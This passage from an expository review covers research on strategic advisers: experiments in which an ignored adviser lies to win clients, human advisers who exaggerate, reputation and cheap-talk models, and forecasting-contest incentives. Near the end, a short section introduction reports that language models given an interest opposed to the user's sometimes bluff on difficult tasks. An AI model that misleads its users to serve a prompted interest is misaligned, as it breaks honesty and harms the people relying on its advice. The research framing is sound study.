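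Freeman and colleagues proved this for experts who look only one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a rule for experts who care about being selected in any future round. Before each choice, the client picks an expert at random for every past round and gives her a penalty point with a probability between one half and three quarters, which rises with her error in that round. He then follows the expert with the fewest points. A bold forecast can never gain an expert more than one point's advantage, and an honest one minimises her risk of a penalty. The proof assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent of each other. Komiyama and colleagues also show that the client's average error approaches that of the best expert over time, so he can get honest advice while still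 learning from outcomes.

### Clients who reason about luck

In the game of Kurvers and colleagues, the client could remove the incentive to lie by staying with one adviser or tossing a coin each round, regardless of who happened to be right. The advisers would then have no incentive to tell the truth either, so he would depend on their having at least a slight preference for honesty. If he could inspect the rack afterwards, he could do better by following whichever adviser had come closest to the true share of black balls. This would reward honesty directly, whatever the draw.

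Outside this game, advisers often differ in what they know, and a client who ignored outcomes would lose useful information. But a client who updates rationally may still get dishonest advice. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, studied two candidates who only want to win an election. Each has private, imperfect information about which policy is best. The voter reasons correctly and elects the candidate whose policy he prefers.

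Suppose the best policy is a normally distributed number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each candidate observes it with an independent, normally distributed error that also has a variance of 1. One candidate observes 3 and the other observes 1. Each candidate's best estimate from her own observation alone is half of it, so honest candidates would propose 1.5 and 0.5. The voter infers both observations from these proposals, and his best estimate is a third of their sum, or 1.33. This is closer to 1.5, so he elects the more extreme candidate. Whenever one honest proposal is farther from 0 than the other, the voter chooses the farther one, so each candidate has an incentive to overreact to her own information.

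In the equilibrium with overreaction that Kartik and colleagues describe, the candidates in this example would propose two thirds of what they observe, which leaves the voter always indifferent between them. His average squared loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 if he had one candidate's honest advice and 0.33 if he could use both candidates' information. Kartik and colleagues show more generally that, under a condition on how the candidates' information is related, the voter does no better than if he used one candidate's information efficiently, in any equilibrium where at least one candidate doesn't randomise. If a candidate won more often with some of her policies than with others, she would switch to those, so in equilibrium choosing between the candidates gains the voter nothing on average.

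In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025), the stronger adviser lies, the reverse of what happens in Kurvers and colleagues' game. Each adviser is either perfectly informed or only better than chance. The client starts out with more confidence in one of them and updates his beliefs rationally, but he doesn't always learn the outcome. The less informed type of adviser cares about her reputation relative to her rival's.

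Suppose the client thinks the stronger adviser has an 80% chance of being perfectly informed and the weaker one a 20% chance, and he knows that a less informed adviser is right 60% of the time. If he expects honesty and never learns who was right, hearing them disagree lowers these chances to about 73% and 5%, while hearing them agree raises them to about 84% and 28%. Disagreement hurts the stronger adviser's reputation much less than her rival's, so she may contradict her own evidence to create it. The weaker adviser has no such advantage to protect and stays honest in equilibrium. If the client learns that the stronger adviser was wrong, he knows that she isn't perfectly informed, so she has this incentive to lie only when the chance of his learning the outcome is not too high. By contrast, the ignored adviser in the game of Kurvers and colleagues needs the client to see the outcome, because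 only a lucky draw can win him over.

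## Do people choose the adviser who lies, and do human advisers lie this way?

People tend to gradually come to favour an adviser who lies while they are ignoring her, at least when most outcomes depend on luck. But human advisers rarely seem to use this strategy. When a client ignores them, they usually overstate the evidence rather than contradict it, and some prefer to agree with their rival or with the client.

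### A choice between two cartoon advisers

Kurvers and colleagues had people play the client for 20 rounds of the game from the previous section. The two advisers were computer-controlled and appeared as cartoon figures. The winning ball came from a rack of 100 balls, and both advisers saw the same 75 of them. Each adviser named a colour and gave her confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

The honest adviser named the colour she saw more of. Her confidence was 1 if that colour made up 51 to 60% of the balls and rose by one for every further ten percentage points. In a quarter of cases, the program moved her confidence up or down by one.

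The strategic adviser was also honest whenever the client had chosen her. When he had not, she was honest only if more than 75% of the balls she saw were the same colour. Otherwise she named the colour she saw less of, with a confidence of 2, 3 or 4 picked at random. This is cruder than the best strategy in the previous section, where an ignored adviser's lies depend on how far behind she is.

In the main version, 15 of the 20 racks held 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and the other five held 90 balls of one colour. The honest adviser reported the majority colour among an odd number of balls, so she always had a majority to report, but on the evenly split racks her report didn't help predict the draw. In the other versions, the 15 harder racks had 60, 70 or 80 balls of one colour.

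### How strongly clients favoured the liar

A client's first choice was a guess, so Kurvers and colleagues fixed the chance of choosing the strategic adviser at 50% in round 1. They then estimated a slope, b, for how that chance changed with each round. If their model used the logit scale, which is standard for choices between two options, the chance in round r is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(r-1)}} .$$

The table applies this formula to round 20. All the results are for the version with 15 evenly split racks.

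| Study | Who chose | Setting | Slope (95% interval) | Strategic adviser's share in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 28 individuals | Online, flat fee | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | 68% |
| Experiment 1 | 40 individuals | Online, paid per win | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| Experiment 2 | 35 individuals | Online, flat fee | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 68% |
| Experiment 3 | 45 individuals | Online, paid per win | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 55% |
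| Experiment 4 | 60 individuals | Laboratory, paid per win | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.11) | 85% |
| Experiment 4 | 30 groups of five, by majority | Laboratory, paid per win | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 76% |
| Experiment 5 | 50 individuals | Online, paid per win | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) | 87% |
| Experiment 5 | 25 groups of three to five, by majority | Online, paid per win | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| Experiment 6 | 50 pairs, by agreement | Laboratory, paid per win | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 72% |

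These shares are for a typical client at the end of the game, when the preference was strongest. Across rounds 2 to 20, a slope of 0.10 means the client chose the strategic adviser about 72% of the time.

Experiment 3 fits poorly with the other results. It repeated the corresponding part of Experiment 1 on the same online platform and for the same pay, yet the slope fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and the two intervals don't overlap. Kurvers and colleagues say that it replicated their main finding, "albeit not significantly", but it would be fairer to call it inconclusive. The other studies still clearly agree on the direction of the effect. The average of all the slopes for individuals, weighted by sample size, is about 0.07, or a share of 79% in the last round.

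Experiments 1 and 2 also varied the strength of the evidence across four levels, with 40 people per level in Experiment 1 and 35 in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, the slopes were 0.10, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03 as the harder racks went from 50 to 80 balls of one colour. In Experiment 2, where clients received a flat fee, they were 0.04, 0.03, 0.00 and −0.01. The preference was strongest when the evidence was weakest, as Kurvers and colleagues had predicted.

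On racks with 80 balls of one colour, the evidence was almost always too strong for the strategic adviser to lie, so clients were choosing between two honest advisers. Any slope at this level should be due to chance, and the estimates were 0.03 and −0.01. A slope of 0.03 elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that lying helped, but the slopes of 0.09 and 0.10 are much harder to attribute to chance.

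### Voting and talking it over

In the group versions, each person voted for an adviser and the majority's choice applied to everyone. Members saw which adviser had won, but not how the others had voted. Individual voters in the laboratory favoured the strategic adviser only mildly, with a slope of 0.03 and 64% choosing her in the last round. Majority voting amplified this preference. If five people each chose her independently 64% of the time, she would win a majority 75% of the time, which is close to the 76% in the table. The groups were about as vulnerable as people playing alone.

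In Experiment 6, two people shared a screen and had to agree on an adviser. The pairs still came to favour the strategic adviser, even though discussion often improves decisions. Their preference was perhaps a little weaker than that of individuals from the same pool of participants, whose slope was 0.08 in this comparison. The intervals overlap slightly, so discussion may not have helped at all.

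### Why the honest adviser loses clients

Kurvers and colleagues found that whether clients changed adviser after a loss depended strongly on what the ignored adviser had said. For individuals facing the weakest evidence, a loss roughly doubled the odds of changing if both advisers had named the same colour, and multiplied them by about six if the ignored adviser had named the other colour. After a win, disagreement between the advisers made little difference.

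These habits work against the honest adviser. While the client follows her, the strategic adviser keeps contradicting her, so whenever the client loses on an evenly split rack, he sees that he would have won with the strategic adviser. Once he switches, the two advisers agree. If he then loses, the honest adviser was wrong too, so he has less reason to go back. The strategic adviser is wrong just as often, but when her lies fail, the client has just won by following the honest adviser and is content to stay.

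On the same logit scale, the switching rates alone would put a typical client with the strategic adviser in about 60% of rounds. A slope of 0.07 over rounds 2 to 20 implies slightly more, 66%, so the switching rates may explain most of the drift.

Voters in the minority, who had backed the adviser their group ignored, showed the reverse pattern. They were most likely to change their vote when the two advisers disagreed and the group won. So they too moved away from an adviser who had just been wrong while the other was right.

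Clients switched advisers less as the game went on. Kurvers and colleagues suggest that this was because more clients had settled on the strategic adviser and so heard the same advice from both advisers. They also suggest that people may explore less towards the end of a game.

### A harmless mistake

Choosing the strategic adviser didn't reduce clients' expected winnings. In the main version, they could expect to win half of the 15 even draws and 90% of the other five, or 12 bets in all, whichever adviser they followed. The results therefore show whom people prefer when the choice doesn't affect their expected winnings, but not that they would stay with a liar who was losing them money.

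The evenly split racks also made lying unusually safe. In those rounds, the strategic adviser contradicted what she had seen, but a client who kept count would have found both advisers right about half the time. When the harder racks had 70 balls of one colour, her lies were usually wrong, and clients' preference for her was weaker in Experiment 1 and absent in Experiment 2.

The experiments also don't establish which part of the strategic adviser's behaviour won clients over. On an even rack, the honest adviser nearly always gave a confidence of 1 or 2, while the strategic adviser's lies had an average confidence of 3, so she both disagreed with him and sounded surer. The switching results suggest that disagreement mattered, but none of the experiments included an adviser who contradicted the evidence with low confidence or one who exaggerated it without contradicting it. Testing an exaggerator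 would be especially useful because human advisers tend to exaggerate.

In their earliest preregistered analysis plans, Kurvers and colleagues said they would exclude participants who never tried both advisers. They kept them after noticing that in every study more of these participants had stayed with the strategic adviser than with the honest one. One can reasonably argue that excluding them would remove part of the effect, because a client who happens to start with the strategic adviser hears both advisers agree and has little reason to leave. But the researchers changed the rule after seeing the data, and the change favoured their hypothesis.

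The paper's summary mentions seven preregistered studies with 802 participants, but one of the seven was a pilot that was not preregistered. The 802 participants were in the other six experiments, and the pilot had 28 more.

### What this says about elections

Kurvers and colleagues suggest their findings help explain the success of political movements that rely on disinformation. They cite David Cameron's claim that Boris Johnson backed Brexit, which he didn't believe in, to help his career. LMU Munich's *Disinformation trumps honesty in competition for social influence* (2021), a press release about the study, adds that unsubstantiated opinions that contradict mainstream views can often appeal to voters.

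The experiments support part of this argument. An opponent with no influence over a decision risks little by disagreeing with it, and will look wise if it turns out badly. Majority voting doesn't remove this advantage, even when every voter wants the group to win.

But elections differ from the game in ways that could change the result. The strategic adviser became honest as soon as the client chose her, whereas a politician who wins with a false claim may go on to act on it. Voters also have their own views about policy, and politicians often want particular policies as well as power. In the game, feedback came immediately and the client could switch every round. The preference for the strategic adviser built up gradually. By the fourth choice, a slope of 0.07 would have raised her share only to 55%, and four general elections can take more than 15 years.

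Voters may also be able to find out who lied. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* notes that people respond less to low-credibility sources over time as they become wary of deceit. Clients in the game never saw the evidence, so they could not become wary in this way.

### Human advisers exaggerate

People who play the adviser behave differently from the programmed liar. In the 2017 experiments with black and white grids, Hertz and colleagues tested two opposite predictions. If people compete for influence, they should sound more certain when the client ignores them and more cautious when he follows them. Social rank theory predicts the reverse. It holds that people also fear exclusion by those they want to impress, and that they tend to act submissively when they feel inferior.

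In the main experiment, 119 people played the adviser, while a computer controlled both the rival adviser and the client. The participants competed for influence only slightly. They overstated the evidence even when the client was following them, and a little more when he wasn't. In the researchers' model, general overconfidence was about ten times as large as the effect of being chosen. About a third of the advisers were instead more confident when the client had chosen them.

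Advisers exaggerated most when the client was ignoring them even though they had recently done better than their rival. Hertz and colleagues measured relative performance by adding points for confident correct advice, deducting points for confident wrong advice, and keeping a running comparison between the two advisers. The programmed liar in Kurvers and colleagues' game always had the same evidence as the other adviser and ignored who deserved to be chosen, whereas human advisers seem to have exaggerated partly because they felt the client was overlooking them.

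Advisers in this experiment could differ in merit. The computer client had sometimes stayed with one adviser throughout because the two gave such similar advice, so the researchers made one adviser's evidence less reliable for a stretch of rounds. For example, if black had a 75% chance of winning, the grid might show that adviser only 55% black squares. This made the client switch more often, but it also meant that advisers were sometimes justified in feeling overlooked.

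Hertz and colleagues also ran a live version with 16 groups of three, with people playing both advisers and the client. Advisers were again most confident when they had the better record but the client ignored them. The clients' choices did not differ significantly from those of the computer client, though 16 clients are too few to show that people follow the same rule.

### Paying to be chosen

Exaggeration could be poor judgement, since advisers saw the grid for only half a second. Paying to be chosen is a clearer sign of wanting influence. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues (2020) let advisers in a similar game give up some of their earnings to raise the chance that the client would choose them next time. Being chosen earned them nothing, so an adviser who cared only about money would not have paid.

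Most advisers paid at least once (39 of 49 online and 38 of 49 in the laboratory). On average they paid in 12% of rounds online and 25% in the laboratory. The sums were tiny. Online, the researchers picked 10 of the 130 rounds at random and deducted 10 cents for each of those in which the adviser had paid, so one payment cost less than a cent on average. The results therefore show only that people place some value on influence.

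Participants might also have paid just because the option was there. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which a payment only raised the adviser's chance of finding out whether the client had chosen her. There, 32 of 50 people never paid, so influence itself was part of the reason participants had paid before.

Advisers were especially likely to pay when the client had ignored them and their advice had just proved correct. In another version, they had to decide whether to pay before the outcome was known. Those the client was ignoring paid more often when the evidence was strong and they were therefore likely to be right. Hertz and colleagues conclude that people paid to advertise their competence rather than to make up for mistakes. The strategic adviser in Kurvers and colleagues' game does almost the opposite, because she risks her reputation when the evidence is weak by naming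 the colour it doesn't favour.

These advisers also expressed more confidence when the client ignored them, so having an honest way to attract his attention didn't stop them exaggerating.

### Advisers who would rather agree

Contradicting a rival in public can be more uncomfortable for some people than for others. *Blend in or stand out* studied social anxiety in 331 online advisers, who each played 70 rounds against a computer-controlled rival. In the first group, advisers again became more confident when the client ignored them, but more anxious advisers adjusted their confidence less.

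In half of the rounds, another group of advisers saw the rival's advice before giving their own. When they did, the more anxious advisers moved closer to the rival's advice than the less anxious ones did. So they were paying attention to her, but they used what they learned to fit in.

Advisers also generally matched the confidence of a rival who was overconfident or well calibrated, but only the more anxious advisers matched a rival who was consistently underconfident. In the last experiment, the two advisers saw different shares of the balls in the rack. Everyone became more cautious when the rival saw more balls, and anxious advisers did so most. Anxious advisers may therefore hold back partly because they doubt their own competence.

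The effects were small, and the researchers measured anxiety rather than changing it, so other differences between people could explain the results. Still, the results show that an adviser's wish to win can give way to another aim, because an ignored adviser who repeats her rival's advice cannot overtake that rival.

Brain scans from the 2017 experiment are consistent with these mixed motives. Activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, rose when the client switched to the adviser being scanned. A later analysis in *Blend in or stand out* found that it also rose when the two advisers gave similar advice. Reward-related activity is only indirect evidence of what people want, but it suggests that advisers may find both winning the client and agreeing with the rival satisfying.

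Advisers can also try to please the client by agreeing with him. Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, studied this with no competing adviser. In four studies, 346 people judged whether the real price of a property was higher or lower than the one shown, and recommended how much to bet on that judgement. They did this once on their own and again after seeing what they believed was the client's opinion. The client was actually a computer program, and half of the opinions it showed contradicted the participant's first answer.

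Advisers moved towards the client's view even when he was wrong. In the first study, they thought their bonus depended on how he rated them, so agreeing with him might have earned them more. In the second, they received a bonus for accuracy instead. The odds that an adviser would reverse her judgement were still 2.3 times as high when a mistaken client disagreed with her as when a mistaken client agreed. There were only two possible answers, so advisers who switched to a mistaken client's view gave up a correct judgement. When the client was right, disagreement multiplied the odds by 6.4, so advisers weren't simply copying him.

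Advisers also adjusted their advice to his attitude to risk. In the first study, when his opinion on a property was hidden, they lowered their suggested bets by about 10 points on a 60-point scale if he was generally cautious and raised them by about 3 if he was bold.

Some of this may have been honest learning. The advisers were mostly young people who knew little about property prices, and another person's opinion can be useful evidence. To separate learning from a wish to please, Luo and colleagues asked advisers in the second study to judge the properties again, either for the same client or for a new one. Those with a new client were less likely to keep the judgements they had changed to suit the first, which suggests they had partly been trying to please him. But the effect did not disappear with a new client, so some advisers had probably changed their minds.

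In the last two studies, the client accepted or rejected each piece of advice, and advisers were slow to notice the periods when he preferred disagreement. When he accepted half of all advice, they agreed with him slightly less often during those periods. When he accepted only 30%, their rate of agreement did not change significantly. Luo and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which advisers, after agreeing with the client, pay more attention to acceptance than to rejection. However, a simpler model, in which people have a fixed tendency to agree, fitted the data almost as well.

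### Why few contradict the evidence

In many situations, an adviser has no need to lie about the colour. The computer client in the 2017 experiment updated influence weights by the rule in the previous section, but used scores from 1, for certain and wrong, to 10, for certain and right, instead of probabilities. Suppose black has a 60% chance and the rival, whom the client is following, honestly backs black with the lowest confidence. She scores 6 if black wins and 5 if white wins. An ignored adviser who claims to be certain scores 10 if she is right, so whether she can take over in that round depends on her current weight:

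| Ignored adviser's weight | Claim most likely to win the client | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.26 | Certain of black | 60% |
| 0.20 to 0.26 | Certain of white | 40% |
| Below 0.20 | No claim is enough | 0 |

She therefore does better to exaggerate unless she is far behind, and contradicting the evidence helps only in a narrow range of weights. If black's chance is 70% and the rival gives a confidence of 2, that range widens to between about 0.14 and 0.33, but the lie then succeeds only 30% of the time. The people in the experiment probably didn't work this out, but they could have learned from experience that exaggerating sometimes won the client back.

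Even where contradiction would work, it takes one more step of reasoning than exaggeration, because the adviser has to see why she should back a colour she expects to lose. To exaggerate, she only has to think that clients like confidence.

People's dislike of lying probably adds to this. An adviser who overstates a 60% chance can tell herself she recommended the right colour, whereas one who names the other colour knows she is misleading the client. Exaggeration can also be unintentional, because an adviser who misjudges the grid may believe what she says. People sounded overconfident even when they had no client to win back, so only the extra confidence they showed when ignored is evidence of strategy.

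Kurvers and colleagues mention other possibilities, including self-image, a wish to help the client and concern for reputation outside the experiment. The studies cannot show how much each matters. But the payments for influence suggest that advisers want the client to recognise their competence, which a lucky lie doesn't demonstrate.

People might lie more if being chosen mattered more to them. Kurvers and colleagues expect the full strategy to be more common in political campaigns, where influence is the main goal. The experiments with human advisers cannot test this, because most participants earned a fixed fee however often the client chose them. *Blend in or stand out* also excluded people whose advice was right less than half the time, on the grounds that they were ignoring the evidence. This would also have removed anyone who deliberately contradicted the evidence often enough to fall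 below that threshold.

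## Does a track record keep advisers honest?

The lies in the last two sections worked because clients judged advisers on a few lucky or unlucky draws. A longer record sometimes keeps advisers honest. Luck evens out over time, so the client should be able to detect a liar, and an adviser who expects this should therefore not lie. But an adviser may also build a good record to profit from one big lie, and a loyal adviser may lie to protect her record.

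### Building credibility and spending it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) asked when to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but she may eventually benefit from using that reputation to deceive.

For example, a client might consult the same adviser before two decisions. Each time, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the adviser knows which, and the client picks a number between 0 and 1. He loses the squared distance between his number and the state, multiplied by the stakes, which are $30 the first time and $100 the second. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend who always tells the truth and a 20% chance that she is an enemy who gains whatever he loses. He learns the state after each decision.

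If the enemy lies about the first decision to a client who expects the truth, she gains 30 dollars. He then knows she is an enemy, so he ignores her and picks 0.5 for the second decision, which costs him 25 dollars and brings her total to 55. If she tells the truth first, he still thinks she is probably a friend. When she then lies about the second decision, he ends up 0.8 away from the state and she gains the 64 dollars he loses. She therefore does better by waiting. If lying about the first decision gained her 50 dollars instead of 30, lying at once would earn her 75 in total, and he could no longer expect the truth about the first decision.

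After the first decision, the client can't tell from the adviser's perfect record whether she is a friend or an enemy, because either would have told the truth. He still gains from listening to her. On average he loses nothing on the first decision and $16 on the second, compared with $7.50 and $25 without advice.

People seem to protect their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which a leader knew more than her followers about the returns on a joint investment, and often stood to gain more from it than they did. Leaders gave up chances to recommend investments that would have paid them, so that followers would believe them later.

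Small initial stakes can also help when the adviser doubts the client's motives. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that if the potential conflict is large, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The larger the conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. But when the client doubts the adviser's motives, this arrangement is risky, because a hostile adviser can wait for the large decision at the end to deceive the client.

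### Lies that pass for mistakes

The enemy in Sobel's model can't hide a lie, because the client knows that the enemy knew the state. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to insiders and market gurus whose information is imperfect. Their honest forecasts can turn out wrong, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

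Suppose an adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and the client starts out 80% sure that she is honest and knows how often a dishonest adviser would lie. The table shows roughly how many pieces of advice he has to check before he is only 5% sure that a dishonest adviser is honest.

| How often she lies | How often her advice is right | Pieces of advice he has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% | 8 |
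| Half the time | 50% | 30 |
| One time in five | 65% | 175 |

An adviser who lies occasionally and makes one forecast a month would take more than 14 years to detect. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) show in *The Confidence Game* that when advisers can pass off lies as honest mistakes, there may be no honest equilibrium.

A long relationship doesn't by itself keep an adviser honest. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) studies a patient adviser who alone knows how much she dislikes lying. If some advisers dislike lying almost enough to be honest, she can lie part of the time and still keep the client's trust. She then earns about as much as she would by committing in advance to her favourite reporting rule. In the urn game, such a rule left the client no better off than he would be with no advice.

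The client could threaten never to believe a caught liar again, but carrying out the threat would deprive him of advice too. After a lie, both sides may therefore prefer to start afresh, and an adviser who foresees this has less to fear. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that in infinitely repeated games, equilibria that survive this kind of renegotiation always give the client less than the best outcome he could get if the threat were firm.

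### Loyal advisers who lie

So far the loyal adviser has told the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that she may not tell the truth even if she wants exactly what the client wants. One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

In a numerical example, a client asks a financial adviser about two risky assets in turn, and sees how the first one does before he asks about the second. Each asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's information about it is right 75% of the time. The client should invest a share of his savings equal to the probability that the asset will do well. He is 80% sure that the adviser is loyal. If she is not, she is biased and wants him to invest as much as possible.

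Morris solves the game backwards. At the second decision, neither kind of adviser has a reputation left to protect, so the loyal one tells the truth and the biased one always says "buy". If the client is 80% sure that the adviser is loyal, he invests 25% when he hears "don't buy" and 67% when he hears "buy", compared with 75% for "buy" if he trusted her completely. Both kinds of adviser therefore want the client's trust going into the second decision.

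Now suppose that at the first decision the loyal adviser is honest and the biased one always says "buy", which is her best choice if she cares equally about both decisions. The client's trust then changes as follows:

| Adviser's message | What the asset does | Client's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy" | Either | 100% |
| "Buy" | Does well | 75% |
| "Buy" | Does badly | 50% |

An adviser who says "buy" loses trust even when she is right, because biased advisers say it more often. A loyal adviser with good news about the first asset must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, she tells the truth unless the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. If the client had started out only 50% sure she was loyal, she would lie if the second decision mattered 12 times as much.

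Beyond that point she can't always be honest. If she sometimes says "don't buy" when her evidence favors buying, "buy" becomes even more suspicious, and the biased adviser has more reason to avoid saying it too. Morris proved that when the second decision is important enough, the first piece of advice carries no information, because both kinds of adviser want so much to look loyal that the client can't tell them apart.

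Morris points out that this is certain to happen only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. But an adviser with a long career ahead of her may always have more at stake later than now. He found that a longer relationship has mixed effects, and informative advice may be impossible even if the loyal adviser is extremely patient.

The client may still be better off keeping a record, because it can lead biased advisers to moderate their advice and helps him learn whether his adviser is biased. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. The loyal adviser's problem also depends on the client knowing which way a disloyal one would lean. In Sobel's model, the enemy wants the opposite of whatever is best for the client, so no particular message makes an adviser look disloyal. Honesty is also possible if advisers care enough about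 the future and either have perfect information or can prove afterwards what they knew.

### Advisers who want to look well informed

Many professionals care less about the client's decision than about seeming good at their job. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose client compares her report with the outcome and rationally updates his opinion of her ability. She has no stake in what he does, so one might expect her to be honest.

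Suppose a stock analyst's information is right 75% of the time on average, and everyone starts out thinking that a stock has an 80% chance of rising. If her information points to a fall, she still thinks a rise is 57% likely, so she predicts a rise to have the best chance of being right. She would have made the same prediction if it had pointed to a rise, so the client learns nothing from her prediction. In this example, she can be honest only if the initial chance of a rise is between 25% and 75%.

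Ottaviani and Sørensen found that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium when the range of possible information is wider. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone expects, because an extreme forecast suggests bad information. But an expert can exaggerate instead if she knows how able she is and the client expects her to report her overall estimate, because better experts tend to hold more extreme views.

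Asking more experts may not help. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) considered experts who speak one after another about the same question, and found that the experts' statements eventually stop being informative. Suppose the initial chance of a rise is 60% and the first analyst predicts one. That raises the chance to 82%, which is too high for the next analyst to contradict the first. If the client consults a hundred more analysts, there is still an 18% risk that they are all wrong.

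Judging advisers against each other makes no difference in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where the client always learns the outcome. In the model where the stronger adviser may lie to protect her lead, honesty is again an equilibrium if the two advisers have similar reputations. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez suggest that such lies could help explain why evaluators disagree more about novel ideas, which are harder to check.

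### Paying every forecaster or only the best

A client who can pay for accuracy doesn't have to rely on reputation. He can pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule such as the quadratic or Brier score, which rewards honesty. If a forecaster reports a probability y, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score is $1-(y-x)^2$. If she believes the probability is p, she expects to score

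$$1-p(1-p)-(y-p)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on her report, y, and it is smallest when y equals her belief, p. If she believes the probability is 80%, she expects a score of 0.84 for reporting 80%, 0.83 for reporting 90% and 0.80 for reporting 100%.

Most forecasting competitions, however, reward the top-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone by score. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. If she reports her true belief, she outscores her rival only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she outscores her rival if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 95% would lower her expected score only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

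A forecaster who has fallen behind may have to misstate her belief to have any chance of winning. Suppose two forecasters both think that black has a 60% chance in the last event of a contest, and the leader says so. If the other also says 60%, she can't catch up. If she is 0.1 points behind, she can win the contest by giving black at least 76%, provided black wins. If she is 0.3 points behind, even giving black 100% isn't enough, so she has to give black 24% or less and hope that white wins. The ignored adviser in Kurvers and colleagues' game faced the same choice, but here the scoring rule is proper and the single prize alone creates the incentive to lie.

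Real forecasters sometimes take their competitors' forecasts into account when choosing their own. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters are not always roughly honest when a contest covers many events, although organisers often assume they will be. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and her rivals know nothing, yet she has a reason to be too cautious. Suppose each of 32 events has a favoured outcome with a 90% chance, and her rivals say 50% every time. If she honestly says 90%, she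 beats them only if more than 70% of the favoured outcomes happen, whereas if she says 70%, she needs only more than 60% to happen. The gain is tiny here, because she would lose less than one time in a thousand by being honest, but the example shows that a leader can also have a reason to misreport.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be approximately honest if both think they have a chance of winning and are sufficiently unsure of each other's forecasts and of the outcomes. With more events, the better forecaster pulls ahead, and the other can stop believing they have a chance.

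### Contest rules that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can guarantee a strict incentive to be honest if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is her score under a proper rule and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. She can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, honesty gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance of winning by her own estimate, and saying 95% gives her 49.4%.

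These chances are close to a coin toss, so the lottery is a poor way to find the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues showed that, under mild technical conditions, no other rule that keeps forecasters honest does better with two forecasters and one event. With many events, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the best forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but it can take many events to get close. If one of two forecasters scores 0.05 higher on average, she wins about 69% of the time after 100 events and 94% after 1,000.

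This version requires forecasters to treat the events as independent, so that learning the outcome of one wouldn't change their forecast of another. Election results in neighbouring states would not qualify. Organisers must also accept that the best scorer may lose, which may be why they rarely use such rules.

### Records that expose a lie

A record works best when the client can tell a lie from bad luck. In *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (Bellucci, Molter and Park, 2019), 31 people tried to pick the higher of two cards. An adviser who had seen one card told them its number, sometimes falsely. They then saw both cards, so they learned whether the adviser had lied and whether they had won. Over time they became less willing to follow dishonest advisers, while winning or losing the previous round had no measurable effect. They followed honest advice only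 about 3 to 10 percentage points more often than dishonest advice. In the experiments by Kurvers and colleagues, by contrast, clients saw only who had been right, and they gradually came to favour the liar.

If the client can see only outcomes, he needs many of them, and he needs to score the advisers' probabilities rather than count their correct calls. Suppose white has a 60% chance in every draw. One adviser reports 60% each time, and another always claims to be certain of white. Both name the right colour equally often, so counting correct calls can't distinguish them. Under the Brier score, scaled so that higher is better, the honest adviser averages 0.76 and the other 0.60. After 25 draws, the honest adviser is ahead 97% of the time.

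A good record is less useful when the adviser has less reason to preserve it, which may be why honesty fell in the last round of Angelova and Regner's experiment. The record is therefore least reassuring when the client faces an unusually large decision or doesn't expect to consult the adviser again.

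## What do AI advisers say when their interests conflict with the user's?

Researchers have recently had language models play the adviser in several of these games, usually by writing the adviser's interest into the prompt. The client is the model's user, although in most of these experiments the user is a formula or a second model rather than a person. The results range from almost complete disclosure to bluffing on most difficult tasks.

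### Announcing the state plus the bias

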